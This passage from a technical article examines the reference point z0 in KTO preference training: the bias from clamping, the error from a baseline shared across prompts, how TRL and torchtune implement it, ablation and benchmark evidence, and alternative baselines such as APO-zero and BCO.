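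The estimate can also be too high, particularly if other models wrote the dataset. Suppose every response in the dataset has an unusual style that the reference model would use once in a million answers, and training raises this to once in ten thousand. The log-probability of responses in that style rises by log 100, or about 4.6 nats, whichever prompt they follow, so z0 is about 4.6. The policy still almost never writes this way, so the change adds only about 0.0004 nats to the true KL divergence.

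This second error is easy to overlook because an estimate of 4.6 nats is better read as a sign that the policy now assigns higher probability to the dataset's responses, but it looks like a sign that the policy has drifted a long way.

### What clamping does

A KL divergence is never negative, so a negative estimate must be too low. Clamping an estimate of −3 to 0, for example, brings it closer to the true value. Clamping therefore never increases the error in an individual microbatch.

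Clamping at zero raises the estimate on average, because it changes negative averages to 0 and leaves positive ones alone. Suppose the mismatched log-ratios are independent and normally distributed, with a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4 nats. The average of four pairs then has a standard deviation of 2 nats, and its mean after clamping is 0.8 nats instead of 0. With 64 pairs, the mean after clamping is 0.2 nats.

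Clamping biases z0 upward relative to the mean of the mismatched log-ratios, but z0 can still be below the true KL divergence. For example, if mismatched pairs make the estimate 5 nats too low and clamping raises it by 0.8 nats, z0 is still 4.2 nats too low. The two errors partly offset each other here, but only by accident, because the clamping error depends on how noisy the microbatch is.

Clamping also means that a developer who logs only z0 cannot tell how negative the average was. Averages of −3 and −300 both give a z0 of 0, although an average of −300 would mean that the dataset's responses had become far less likely after unrelated prompts.

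We could instead use an estimator that can't be negative, such as exp(d) − 1 − d from PyTorch's documentation, where d is the reference model's log-probability minus the policy's (the negative of the log-ratio). PyTorch applies the formula to single tokens, but it also works for whole responses. On samples from the policy, exp(d) averages to 1, so the formula averages to the KL divergence.

On mismatched pairs, exp(d) needn't average to 1, and the results can be much worse than with clamping. For the first illustrative microbatch, the formula gives an average of 2.5. For the second, with log-ratios of −6, −2, −3 and −1, it gives 104. Nearly all of this comes from the pair with a log-ratio of −6, because exp(6) is about 403. With z0 = 104 and β = 0.1, an undesirable response with a log-ratio of zero would have almost no influence on training. KTO's simple average is cruder, but one unlikely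 response doesn't dominate it in this way.

### One baseline for many prompts

The ideal z0 depends on the prompt, so subtracting it in KTO cancels log Z(x), which is constant for a given prompt. A z0 shared across the microbatch can remove only the microbatch's average log Z(x).

To see this, suppose the policy has reached the optimum, so that every log-ratio equals r(x, y)/β − log Z(x). Leave out the clamp for the moment. Averaging over the mismatched pairs gives

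z0 = r̄/β − L̄

where r̄ is the average reward of the mismatched pairs and L̄ is the average of log Z(x) over the prompts. For example k, we then have

log-ratio − z0 = (r(x_k, y_k) − r̄)/β − (log Z(x_k) − L̄)

The last bracket doesn't cancel. It averages to zero over the microbatch, but it can be positive or negative for a particular prompt. With a z0 for the same prompt, the right-hand side would be (r(x_k, y_k) − R(x_k))/β, where R(x_k) is the policy's expected reward on that prompt.

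Subtracting the average log Z across prompts does not cancel each prompt's own log Z when the values differ. For example, the earlier prompt has responses A, B and C with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. A second prompt has the same reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but rewards of 0, 2 and 4. With β = 1, the values of log Z are 1.027 and 2.613, so subtracting their average leaves −0.793 for the first prompt and 0.793 for the second.

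Even a perfect estimate of the average KL divergence would cause trouble here, because the policy has moved further on the second prompt:

| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| True KL divergence | 0.323 | 0.916 |
| Log-ratio of the best response | 0.973 | 1.387 |
| Log-ratio minus the prompt's own KL | 0.650 | 0.472 |
| Log-ratio minus the average KL, 0.619 | 0.354 | 0.768 |

The best response to the first prompt is the better of the two when each is measured against the policy's expected reward on its own prompt, but the shared baseline reverses the order. The shared baseline can also turn a loss into a gain. For example, a very rare response to the second prompt with a reward of 3.4 would be slightly below the policy's expected reward of 3.528, but its log-ratio of 0.787 would be above the shared baseline of 0.619.

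These errors change how much weight each example gets, but not the direction of its update. In a dataset whose prompts vary widely, KTO will give some examples too much weight and others too little because of their prompts.

The derivation shows another problem with r̄. A mismatched response is usually a terrible answer to its new prompt, so a sensible reward function would score it low. If β is 0.1 and a mismatched response has a reward 2 points below β log Z(x), its log-ratio at the optimum is −20. The average over mismatched pairs would then be well below zero and KTO would clamp it to zero, so subtracting it wouldn't remove even the average of log Z(x).

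KTO doesn't train on mismatched pairs, so nothing directly pushes the policy towards such values. In practice, z0 depends on how the network generalises from the matched pairs. This is a reason to be careful with arguments that treat KTO's actual baseline as the KL divergence at the optimum.

Response length adds more variation. Hugging Face's 2025 code sums the log-probabilities of a response's tokens without dividing by their number, so longer responses can contribute much more to the average. Suppose the policy has raised every token's log-probability by 0.01 nats. A 400-token response then has a log-ratio of 4, and a 20-token response has a log-ratio of 0.2. If a microbatch contains one of each, z0 is 2.1, so the long response's log-ratio is above z0 and the short one's is below it, although the change per token is the same.

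### What mismatched pairs may be good for

The average is a poor measure of the KL divergence, but it does measure how much more likely the dataset's responses have become after prompts they don't answer. One interpretation is that z0 captures changes in likelihood that don't depend on the prompt.

To make this precise, let g(y) be the average log-ratio of a response y over many unrelated prompts, and call the remainder s(x, y):

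log-ratio = g(y) + s(x, y)

The part g(y) includes changes in tone, formatting, stock phrases and language. If the policy learns to open every answer politely, a polite answer gains probability after any prompt. The part s(x, y) is the change that depends on the prompt, such as learning the answer to a particular question. Before clamping, the average over mismatched pairs estimates the mean of g(y) over the responses in the dataset.

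In the first illustrative microbatch, y1 has a log-ratio of 12 after its own prompt and 3 after x4. On this reading, roughly 3 of the 12 nats may be a general gain, and the other 9 may be specific to the prompt. A single unrelated prompt gives only a rough measure of g(y), but we can do the same sum for all four responses:

| Response | After its own prompt | After another prompt | Difference | What KTO uses |
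|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1, desirable | 12 | 3 | 9 | 11 |
| y2, undesirable | −9 | −1 | −8 | −10 |
| y3, desirable | 15 | 4 | 11 | 14 |
| y4, undesirable | −20 | −2 | −18 | −21 |

The two desirable responses have become more likely even after the wrong prompt, and the two undesirable ones less likely. KTO averages these changes, so they mostly cancel and z0 is only 1. Subtracting z0 removes the change that all the responses share, but leaves the general difference between desirable and undesirable ones.

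This is probably good if the developer wants to teach the general difference. If users dislike rude answers, the policy should make rude answers less likely after every prompt, and a baseline that removed this change for each response would hide the progress. If the difference is accidental, for example because the desirable responses all came from one model with a recognisable style, z0 does little to stop the policy from learning that style.

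The interpretation fits the KTO paper's claim that blunt increases in reward raise z0, since such increases would also raise the rewards of mismatched pairs. It also suggests that z0 should be larger when most labels are desirable, because fewer downward changes would offset the upward ones. This account is plausible but not yet established. A developer could test it by scoring the same responses after many unrelated prompts during training.

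### How the estimator changed

The first version of the KTO paper already used unrelated responses and a clamp at zero, but it defined the reference point as an average over all the prompts in the dataset. A shared value was correct under that definition, but it only approximates the current z0, which is specific to one prompt. The current paper also specifies the shift by one place, whereas the first version specified only that the unrelated responses came from the same batch.

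Ethayarajh and colleagues originally justified the average by assuming that people judge an answer in relation to all the prompts and responses they have seen. They started from the expected reward of the optimal policy over the whole dataset. By the formula for the reward, this equals

β × (average KL divergence) + β × (average of log Z(x))

The KTO paper removes the second term by assuming that the partition function averages to zero. This is impossible as written, since Z(x) is a sum of non-negative terms, at least one of which is positive. The intended quantity must be its logarithm. That assumption is possible, because adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change the preferences, and we can choose the constant so that log Z(x) is zero. But then the reward scale is a convention chosen for convenience, and there's no particular reason to think that people's judgements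 follow it.

Developers also used another baseline under the name KTO. According to *IPO & KTO & cDPO loss, DPOTrainer enhancements, automatic tags for xxxTrainer*, the notes for an early release of Hugging Face's TRL library, KTO was first added to the library as an extra loss in the DPO trainer, called kto_pair. The trainer expected preference pairs, so every prompt came with a chosen and a rejected response.

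PyTorch's *DPOLoss*, a documentation page for the fine-tuning library torchtune, lists kto_pair as one of four loss types and says that the code follows TRL's. The only log-probabilities the function takes are those of the chosen and rejected responses under the two models. It has no input for a response scored after the wrong prompt, so kto_pair couldn't have used the KTO paper's mismatched pairs.

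The chosen and rejected halves of the batch appear to have supplied each other's baselines. The baseline for the chosen responses was the average log-ratio of the rejected responses, clamped at zero, and the baseline for the rejected responses was the clamped average for the chosen ones. Both models scored each response after its own prompt, not after a mismatched one.

Suppose the four matched log-ratios from the first illustrative microbatch came from two preference pairs, with 12 and 15 for the chosen responses and −9 and −20 for the rejected ones. The rejected responses have a negative average, −14.5, so the baseline for the chosen responses is 0. The chosen responses average 13.5, which becomes the baseline for the rejected ones. With this baseline and β = 0.1, the factor that scales the gradient for the response at −9 is 0.086, compared with 0.197 when z0 is 1.

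As training succeeds, the log-ratios of the chosen responses rise, and so does the baseline for the rejected responses, which makes the loss on rejected responses saturate sooner. The baseline for the chosen responses stays at zero as long as the log-ratios of the rejected ones average below zero. This asymmetry, which the argument for KTO does not require, comes from using the extreme, deliberately selected responses that Ethayarajh and colleagues wanted to keep out of the estimate.

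With one preference pair in the batch, kto_pair is close to DPO. If both log-ratios are positive, the chosen response's baseline is the rejected response's log-ratio for the same prompt, so log Z(x) cancels as it does in DPO. In larger batches it no longer cancels this way, because the baseline averages over several prompts. Results from kto_pair, whether good or bad, are therefore weak evidence about the mismatched-pair baseline.

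torchtune later dropped the option. By version 0.4, PyTorch listed only β and a label-smoothing setting for its DPO loss, with no choice of loss type.

TRL now has a separate trainer for KTO, which accepts single labelled responses and uses mismatched pairs. The 2025 code shifts the responses in the opposite direction from the paper, so four examples give the pairs (x1, y4), (x2, y1), (x3, y2) and (x4, y3). The direction makes no difference on average, although it can change z0 for a particular microbatch. The code builds the pairs once, before training starts, and reads the data in a fixed order so that the same responses appear in the matched and mismatched halves of each microbatch. A comment in the code recommends this arrangement for best results.

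Because the pairs are fixed and the reference model is frozen, the trainer can also compute the reference model's scores in advance. It has to recompute the policy's scores after each update, because the policy has changed. Hugging Face's 2026 documentation, *KTO Trainer*, still describes taking a mismatched response from elsewhere in the batch and requires the data to stay in order.

When training runs on several devices, the 2025 code averages their estimates before clamping. Suppose the two illustrative microbatches run on two devices, with averages of 1 and −3. The joint average is −1, so both devices use a z0 of 0. If each device clamped its own average, as the formula for a single microbatch implies, the first would use 1 and the second 0. Averaging first reduces the upward bias from clamping, but it also makes each device's baseline depend on the prompts and responses on all the others.

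## How strong is the evidence for KTO and its reference point?

There is reasonable evidence that KTO can match DPO, although the best-known experiments give conflicting results about which method is better. The evidence for the reference point is much weaker. When Ethayarajh and colleagues set z0 to zero, KTO kept most of its lead over DPO on mathematics problems. When they gave KTO the same value function as DPO, most of that lead disappeared. They didn't compare mismatched pairs with any other way of estimating z0.

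### The 2024 ablation

Ethayarajh and colleagues started with Zephyr-β-SFT, a version of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral-7B fine-tuned on chat data. They trained it for one pass through UltraFeedback, separately with DPO, KTO and several altered versions of KTO. They tested the resulting models on school mathematics (GSM8K), difficult reasoning tasks (BBH), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), questions in several languages (TydiQA), programming (HumanEval) and instruction following (AlpacaEval 2).

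| Training | GSM8K | BBH | MMLU | TydiQA | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.0 | 46.3 | 57.2 | 36.3 | 30.1 | 6.4 | 35.9 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 58.2 | 36.5 | 30.1 | 7.8 | 36.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 | 31.2 | 30.9 | 12.5 | 39.9 |
| KTO with z0 = 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 58.5 | 29.0 | 30.7 | 12.1 | 38.1 |
| KTO with log σ in place of σ | 42.5 | 43.2 | 58.3 | 36.6 | 30.6 | 7.4 | 36.4 |

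KTO beat DPO by 13.5 points on GSM8K, and by 9.5 points when its reference point, z0, was set to zero. On BBH, the same change reduced KTO's lead from 8.5 points to 4.9. The reference point looks more important in the average over all six benchmarks, where the lead fell from 3.8 points to 2.0.

Replacing KTO's value function with log σ, the function in DPO's loss, lowered scores more, by 11.0 points on GSM8K and 9.4 on BBH. With log σ, a desirable response far below z0 keeps a large weight, whereas under KTO's original function it loses influence. The altered KTO still learned from single labels and subtracted z0, yet it scored within one point of DPO on five of the six benchmarks and 2.5 points above it on GSM8K. Most of the difference between KTO and DPO in this experiment therefore seems to come from how the two losses treat hard examples.

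Another variant used a linear value function. Every example then has the same weight throughout training, so z0 has no effect on the updates. The BBH score fell sharply to 6.1.

TydiQA is the exception to KTO's good results, with KTO scoring 5.3 points below DPO and 5.1 below the starting model. Setting z0 to zero made this worse, but switching the value function to log σ removed the deficit, so the original value function may have hurt on TydiQA even though it helped with mathematics.

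### How much weight the ablation can bear

Every GSM8K score in these ablations is a multiple of 0.5, as it would be if the test used 200 problems. In that case, the 4-point drop from removing z0 amounts to eight problems. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 5 points if we treat them as independent, so the drop could easily be chance. The 13.5-point lead over DPO and the 11-point drop from using log σ are harder to attribute to chance. Ethayarajh and colleagues sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.7, which adds some randomness, and they report one score per variant without error bars.

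Small changes to other settings moved the scores as much as removing z0 did. Raising λ_D, the weight on desirable examples, from 1 to 1.33 lowered the BBH score by 7.2 points, twice the drop from removing z0, even though 1.33 is within the range that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend. A variant without a reference model averaged 38.8, slightly above the variant without z0. However, it used a λ_D of 1.75, and nearby values lowered its scores by several points.

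Even if the drop from removing z0 is real, it shows only that the mismatched-pair estimate worked better than zero. A fixed positive number, an average over matched pairs, or a KL divergence measured on the policy's own responses might have worked just as well. Ethayarajh and colleagues also didn't test KTO without the clamp. They don't report z0's values during these runs, so we can't tell whether setting z0 to 0 changed the baseline by a fraction of a nat or by tens of nats.

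Their larger comparison, on the seven Pythia and Llama models described earlier, provides even less evidence about z0. In those runs, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used a subset of the preferred responses as targets. Ethayarajh and colleagues explain that when SFT has already covered the desirable responses, the estimate of z0 quickly approaches zero, and developers can skip it. The reference point therefore probably contributed little to KTO's good results after SFT on those models.

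### A larger effect in a diffusion model

In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) found a clearer benefit from a baseline. They adapted KTO to LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model that fills in masked tokens across the whole response instead of writing from left to right. Computing the exact probability of a response is impractical in such a model, so they used a noisy estimate of a lower bound on it.

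Their baseline is the average log-ratio of the matched responses in the batch, with no clamp. They trained the model with and without it at three combinations of β and learning rate, then asked GPT-4o mini to compare the answers with those of the original model:

| β | Learning rate | Win rate without a baseline | Win rate with the batch average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5e-6 | 55.5% | 64.8% |
| 0.1 | 1e-6 | 60.6% | 65.9% |
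| 0.2 | 1e-6 | 57.4% | 64.7% |

The gains range from 5.3 to 9.3 points, and the 90% interval for the 65.9% figure extends only about 2 points either side. The baseline also made the choice of settings matter less, as win rates varied across settings by about 5 points without it and just over 1 point with it.

This is better evidence than the GSM8K ablation for having a baseline, but it doesn't support using mismatched pairs. Jindal and colleagues used the matched average that Ethayarajh and colleagues had rejected as unrepresentative, and they didn't test a mismatched version. The result may also depend on the noisy probability estimates in Jindal and colleagues' method, since they chose the baseline partly to reduce variance.

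### KTO with and without fine-tuning first

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on seven models, using GPT-4 to judge each model's answers against the SFT targets. When they ran SFT first, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size from 1 to 30 billion parameters. When they skipped SFT, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The Pythia models showed no significant difference.

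KTO's clearest wins came from training without SFT, which DPO users normally avoid. Without SFT, DPO made the Llama models ramble and invent entire conversations, while KTO kept response length roughly constant. The judge's criteria included conciseness as well as helpfulness and harmlessness, so rambling would have lowered DPO's win rate. KTO therefore has a real advantage for developers who want to skip SFT, but the same experiment supports a tie for those who don't.

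### Fewer labels and unbalanced labels

The data in these 2024 experiments was converted from preference data, so Ethayarajh and colleagues checked whether KTO was benefiting from seeing both responses to each prompt. They kept only one response per prompt in UltraFeedback, which halved the data. The average score fell only slightly, from 39.9 to 39.7, and the GSM8K score was 50.0, still 10 points above DPO's.

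Another test used KTO to train Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a dataset of human-written conversations, with only one response kept per prompt. This removed 72% of the data. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to the SFT targets 63.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% for KTO on all the data and 60.0% for DPO. The margins of error are about 3.6 points at the 90% level, so KTO on the reduced data was about as good as DPO but not clearly better.

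These tests show that KTO doesn't need both responses from a preference pair. They don't fully reproduce feedback from a thumbs-up button, because a "desirable" response in UltraFeedback was still one that had been preferred over another response to the same prompt.

To test unbalanced labels, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples and trained Llama-7B on the rest. At the extreme, this left one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones. To compensate, they raised λ_D, the weight on desirable examples, to 13.33, which gave the desirable examples 1.33 times the total weight of the undesirable ones. KTO still outperformed DPO, which had all the data. The test therefore shows that KTO works on unbalanced data after reweighting, but not how it performs at the default weights.

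The baseline was also weak. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that preference training gave almost no improvement over SFT alone on models of up to 7 billion parameters, so beating DPO on Llama-7B is easier than beating it on a model where DPO helps.

Jindal and colleagues also varied the balance of desirable and undesirable examples, reweighting the two classes to have equal total influence. Removing desirable examples reduced the win rate much more than removing undesirable ones. Reweighting makes each remaining desirable example count for more, but it can't restore the variety of the examples that are gone. A product team with many complaints and few compliments can still train with KTO, but will probably lose some performance from the imbalance.

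Ethayarajh and colleagues also trained KTO with desirable examples only. The average benchmark score was 31.1 with β at 0.1 and 29.6 with β at 0.01, compared with 29.7 for SFT on the same responses. Most of KTO's advantage over SFT therefore seems to require some undesirable examples.

### Human judges

Ethayarajh and colleagues also asked people to judge the two Mistral-7B models trained on OpenAssistant. For each of 256 sampled prompts, paid annotators chose between a model's answer and the SFT target. They skipped questions that needed specialist knowledge, such as coding, which left 214 comparisons for each model.

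| Judge | KTO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 72.9% ± 5.3 | 62.1% ± 5.7 |
| GPT-4 | 65.2% ± 3.6 | 60.0% ± 3.7 |

The margins are 90% intervals. The 10.8-point difference in the human judgements is significant at the 5% level and corresponds to about 23 more wins for KTO. The 5.2-point difference in GPT-4's judgements is not significant.

This human evaluation is the best direct evidence that people prefer KTO's answers, but it covers one model and one dataset, and nobody compared KTO and DPO answers directly. Individual human judgements agreed with GPT-4 68.7% of the time for the KTO model and 65.9% for the DPO model. Two judges choosing independently at the win rates in the table would agree about 57% and 52% of the time by chance. GPT-4 was therefore only a rough substitute for these annotators, which raises doubts about the other comparisons of answer quality that use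 a model as judge, as most do.

### Did both methods have good settings?

In their main comparisons, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained every method at DPO's default learning rate, but they found that KTO's best rate is usually 2 to 10 times DPO's. For models with 8 billion parameters, they recommend 5e-6 for KTO and cite 5e-7 as the default for DPO. If they are right, the comparisons understate KTO's performance.

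The shared learning rate may have been wrong for DPO as well. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik (2026) trained models of several sizes on a dense grid of settings and found that DPO's performance depends strongly on the learning rate and β. He concludes that developers need to tune both for each model, dataset and evaluation, and that held-out loss is a poor guide to the best settings. In the Zephyr experiment, DPO raised the average score by only 0.2 points, which could be because DPO suits this data badly or because its settings were poorly chosen.

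Recent papers differ on how DPO's learning rate should compare with KTO's. *GAW-PO* (2026) follows a training recipe for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 and uses 2e-6 for DPO but 1e-6 for KTO. The KTO rate is the maximum TRL recommends for a β of 0.1, and *GAW-PO* warns that higher rates degrade KTO's training. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) uses 5e-8 for both, with β at 0.2 for DPO and 0.5 for KTO. Batch sizes and optimisers also affect the best rate, so these choices needn't contradict the 2024 advice. However, a small difference in a results table may come from these choices rather than from the losses.

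KTO also has more settings to tune than DPO. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) counts three for KTO (β and the two label weights) and one for DPO (β), and notes that tuning is often expensive. The extra settings can give KTO an advantage when researchers have the budget to tune them. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) makes this point about its own comparison on Anthropic's dialogue data, though its new method, EXPO, still beat KTO there. A fair test would tune each method on the same model and data, with the same amount of compute.

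### Where KTO falls behind DPO

KTO clearly lost to DPO in a set of results that Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, used as baselines. They copied the scores for standard DPO and KTO from *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), so these are 2024 results too. One set of models started from the Llama-3-8B base model after SFT on chat data, and the other from Meta's own Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

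| Starting model and benchmark | Before preference training | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, AlpacaEval 2 | 8.5 | 18.2 | 14.2 |
| Base, Arena-Hard | 3.2 | 15.9 | 12.5 |
| Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 24.9 | 40.3 | 33.1 |
| Instruct, Arena-Hard | 19.1 | 32.6 | 26.4 |

The AlpacaEval 2 figures are win rates adjusted for response length, with standard errors of 0.8 points. KTO's deficits of 4.0 and 7.2 points are too large to be explained by evaluation noise, though the standard errors don't include variation between training runs.

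This result is hard to reconcile with the Zephyr experiment, because the recipes are so similar. In both, the base model went through SFT on UltraChat and then preference training on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2, without the length adjustment, KTO's win rate is 12.5% on Zephyr and 12.4% on Llama-3, while DPO's is 7.8% on Zephyr and 15.5% on Llama-3. The experiments therefore differ mostly in how well DPO performed. The different base models may explain some of this, but DPO may also have had poor settings in the Zephyr experiment. If so, the 13.5-point lead on GSM8K overstates KTO's advantage.

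The Instruct models were trained on a different kind of data. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote eight responses to each prompt, and a ranking model picked the best and the worst to form a pair. This data should suit DPO because the responses came from the starting model itself and the two in each pair probably differed clearly in quality.

Gorbatovski and colleagues then ran their own experiments, replacing the reference model with a copy of the current policy every 32 steps, which resets every log-ratio to zero. On the Instruct model, KTO's AlpacaEval 2 score rose to 41.3, only 1.5 points behind DPO with the same change. On the base model, the change helped DPO far more than KTO, and the gap widened from 4.0 to 11.2 points. Freezing the reference model may therefore explain much of KTO's deficit on the Instruct model, but it can't explain the deficit on the base model.

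KTO did better than DPO and IPO on a small artificial problem that Gorbatovski and colleagues used to study overoptimisation, the loss of quality as the policy moves further from the reference model. DPO and IPO shifted probability to responses outside the training data, but KTO showed no sign of this. The advantage didn't carry over to a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on dialogue, where all three methods lost quality at high KL divergence.

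Researchers also expect KTO to do better on some tasks, such as tool calls, where a model writes a command for another program. A good and a bad tool call may differ only in the value of one parameter. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) argues that DPO fails on such pairs because the gradients of the two responses almost cancel, and supports this with plots of DPO's loss and gradient during training. This is a weaker argument for KTO, because if both responses are in the same batch and have similar log-ratios, KTO gives them nearly equal weights and opposite signs, so their gradients almost cancel too.

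Labels that never came from pairs are the fairest test of KTO's purpose, but DPO usually can't take part in it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MR-ALIGN*, labelled about 7,000 reasoning traces from Qwen3-8B. A trace was positive if the model answered correctly only when it reasoned first, and negative if it answered correctly only when it didn't. They then compared KTO with SFT on questions with short factual answers:

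| Model and method | NQ-Open | SciQ | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, SFT | 34.4 | 68.2 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, KTO | 35.5 | 69.3 | 4.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, SFT | 10.9 | 36.1 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, KTO | 8.5 | 28.5 | 1.9 |

When Qwen3-8B learned from its own traces, KTO scored about one point higher than SFT on two of the three tests. KTO did worse than SFT on all three when the DeepSeek model learned from those traces, possibly because that model had more to gain from copying good traces, which SFT does directly. KTO still greatly improved the DeepSeek model's original scores of 2.9, 13.6 and 1.0. On Qwen3-4B, KTO scored slightly below the untrained model on all three tests. Wang and colleagues describe their z0 as a moving average across the dataset, so these results don't test the mismatched-pair estimate from a single microbatch, even though each trace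 naturally has its own label.

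## What other baselines have been tried?

Researchers have replaced KTO's mismatched-pair estimate with zero, a running average of rewards, or the average reward in the training batch. These substitutes need less computation, and there is little evidence that they work worse. None of them cancels log Z(x), which is constant for a given prompt but differs between prompts. Averaging rewards over several responses to the same prompt does cancel it, but requires generating those responses.

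### What a shared baseline leaves behind

Let c be any number that a method subtracts from every log-ratio in a batch, and let KL(x) be the policy's divergence from the reference model on prompt x. At the optimum, KL(x) equals R(x)/β − log Z(x), where R(x) is the policy's expected reward on that prompt. Combining this with the formula for the log-ratio gives

log-ratio − c = (r(x, y) − R(x))/β + (KL(x) − c)

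The term (r(x, y) − R(x))/β is the comparison KTO is meant to make. The remainder, KL(x) − c, is an error that is zero only if c equals KL(x), the prompt's own divergence.

In the earlier two-prompt example, subtracting the average divergence left the best responses to the two prompts in the wrong order. No other shared value, including zero, would fix this, because subtracting the same amount from both doesn't change their order.

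Small errors in z0 have little effect at β = 0.1, so sharing a baseline across prompts should matter most when the policy has moved tens of nats from the reference model on some prompts and hardly at all on others.

### Zero

Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves fall back on zero when supervised fine-tuning has already covered the desirable responses. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, made zero the standard choice in a loss called APO-zero. Two of them, Winnie Xu and Douwe Kiela, had also worked on KTO. For a preference pair, the loss is

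L_APO-zero = −σ(β × log-ratio of y_w) + σ(β × log-ratio of y_l)

Hugging Face offers an unpaired version in its KTO trainer. Up to a constant, a desirable response contributes −σ(β × log-ratio) to the loss and an undesirable one contributes σ(β × log-ratio). This is the KTO loss with z0 = 0 and equal weights, so the 2024 ablation had already tested it. The unpaired version needs two log-probabilities per example instead of four, and it works with a batch of one and with data in any order. The mismatched-pair estimate is still the trainer's default in 2026.

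With the baseline c set to 0, the error is KL(x), so the dividing line drops from R(x) to β log Z(x), which still varies with the prompt. Compared with using the true divergence, using zero makes the loss level off sooner on desirable responses that have gained probability and later on undesirable responses that have lost it.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared APO-zero with KTO-pair, a version of KTO that trains on preference pairs and keeps a KL term. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts, then tested it on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The figures below are percentage-point changes in score from the starting model, averaged over 18 checkpoints. June and August refer to two 2024 editions of the test.

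| Preferred and rejected answers | KTO-pair, June | APO-zero, June | KTO-pair, August | APO-zero, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from other models | −2.89 | −1.99 | 1.18 | 1.26 |
| Both from the model itself | −0.51 | 0.02 | 1.13 | 2.19 |
| GPT-4-turbo's revision over the model's original | 0.79 | 2.93 | 2.92 | 4.39 |
| GPT-4-turbo's own answer over the model's | −5.21 | −2.72 | 0.50 | −12.02 |

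APO-zero scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, but on the first two datasets the gaps are smaller than the variation between checkpoints of a single run. In the remaining comparison, on the last dataset, APO-zero scored much lower. Even KTO-pair lowered the June score considerably on that dataset.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained with TRL, whose kto_pair option computed its baselines from responses scored after their own prompts, so the comparison may not involve mismatched pairs.

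Their results also point to a problem that no baseline can solve. On the first dataset, models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the preferred answers, so making those answers more likely could make the model worse. The best loss there was APO-down, which lowers the probability of both responses but lowers the rejected one's more:

L_APO-down = σ(β × log-ratio of y_w) − σ(β × (log-ratio of y_w − log-ratio of y_l))

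It improved the average scores by 0.64 and 3.52 points. No choice of z0 lets KTO do this, because z0 never reverses the push on a desirable response. As D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue, whether an answer is desirable depends on the model being trained. A good example for a weak model can be a bad one for a stronger model, and then the label needs to change.

### The midpoint between good and bad responses

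Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, started from ordinary logistic regression. Their method, BCO, treats the implicit reward as the score of a classifier that predicts whether a response has a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. To connect this with DPO, let s_w and s_l be the implicit rewards of a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt. Multiplying out two brackets gives

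(1 + e^(−s_w)) (1 + e^(s_l)) = 1 + e^(−(s_w − s_l)) + e^(−s_w) + e^(s_l)

The logarithm of the left side is the classifier's total loss on the two responses, −log σ(s_w) − log σ(−s_l). DPO's loss on the pair is the logarithm of 1 + e^(−(s_w − s_l)). The other two terms on the right are positive, so the classifier's loss is always higher than DPO's. Pushing the classifier's loss towards zero therefore pushes DPO's loss towards zero too, though the policy that minimises one may not minimise the other.

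Subtracting a number δ from both rewards doesn't change their difference, so the inequality holds for any δ. Jung and colleagues prove that the excess, e^(−(s_w − δ)) + e^(s_l − δ), is smallest when δ is midway between s_w and s_l. Each response is then half of DPO's gap away from δ, and log Z(x) cancels. Single labels don't supply the second response, however, so BCO uses averages over the data instead:

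δ = ½ × (average implicit reward of desirable responses + average implicit reward of undesirable responses)

In practice, BCO keeps a moving average of δ during training. This requires log-probabilities only for the labelled responses, but the average is taken over different prompts, so log Z(x) no longer cancels.

We have to divide δ by β to compare it with z0. In the first illustrative microbatch, the midpoint of the two class averages is −0.5 nats, the same as the plain average of the matched log-ratios. Replacing the fourth response with a desirable one raises the plain average to 8 nats but the midpoint only to 2.3. The midpoint is therefore less subject to one objection to baselines from matched pairs, that they are sensitive to the mix of labels.

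BCO doesn't clamp δ, so the baseline can fall below zero when preferred and rejected responses both become less likely. For the earlier pair, with log-ratios of −5 and −30 and β = 0.1, setting δ = 0 gives a classifier loss of 1.02 and a gradient weight of 0.62 on the preferred response. Setting δ to the midpoint of the two rewards, −1.75, reduces the loss to 0.50, much closer to DPO's 0.079. But it also reduces the weight to 0.22, which weakens the pressure to restore the preferred response's probability.

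The other part of BCO deals with prompts that get mostly one label. If users like a model's writing and dislike its code, the desirable examples will mostly concern writing and the undesirable ones coding. BCO trains a small classifier to estimate p, the probability that a prompt came from the desirable examples, and multiplies the loss on undesirable responses by p/(1 − p). An undesirable response to a coding prompt with p = 0.2 gets a weight of 0.25, and one to a writing prompt with p = 0.8 gets a weight of 4. This corrects the mix of prompts without estimating log Z(x).

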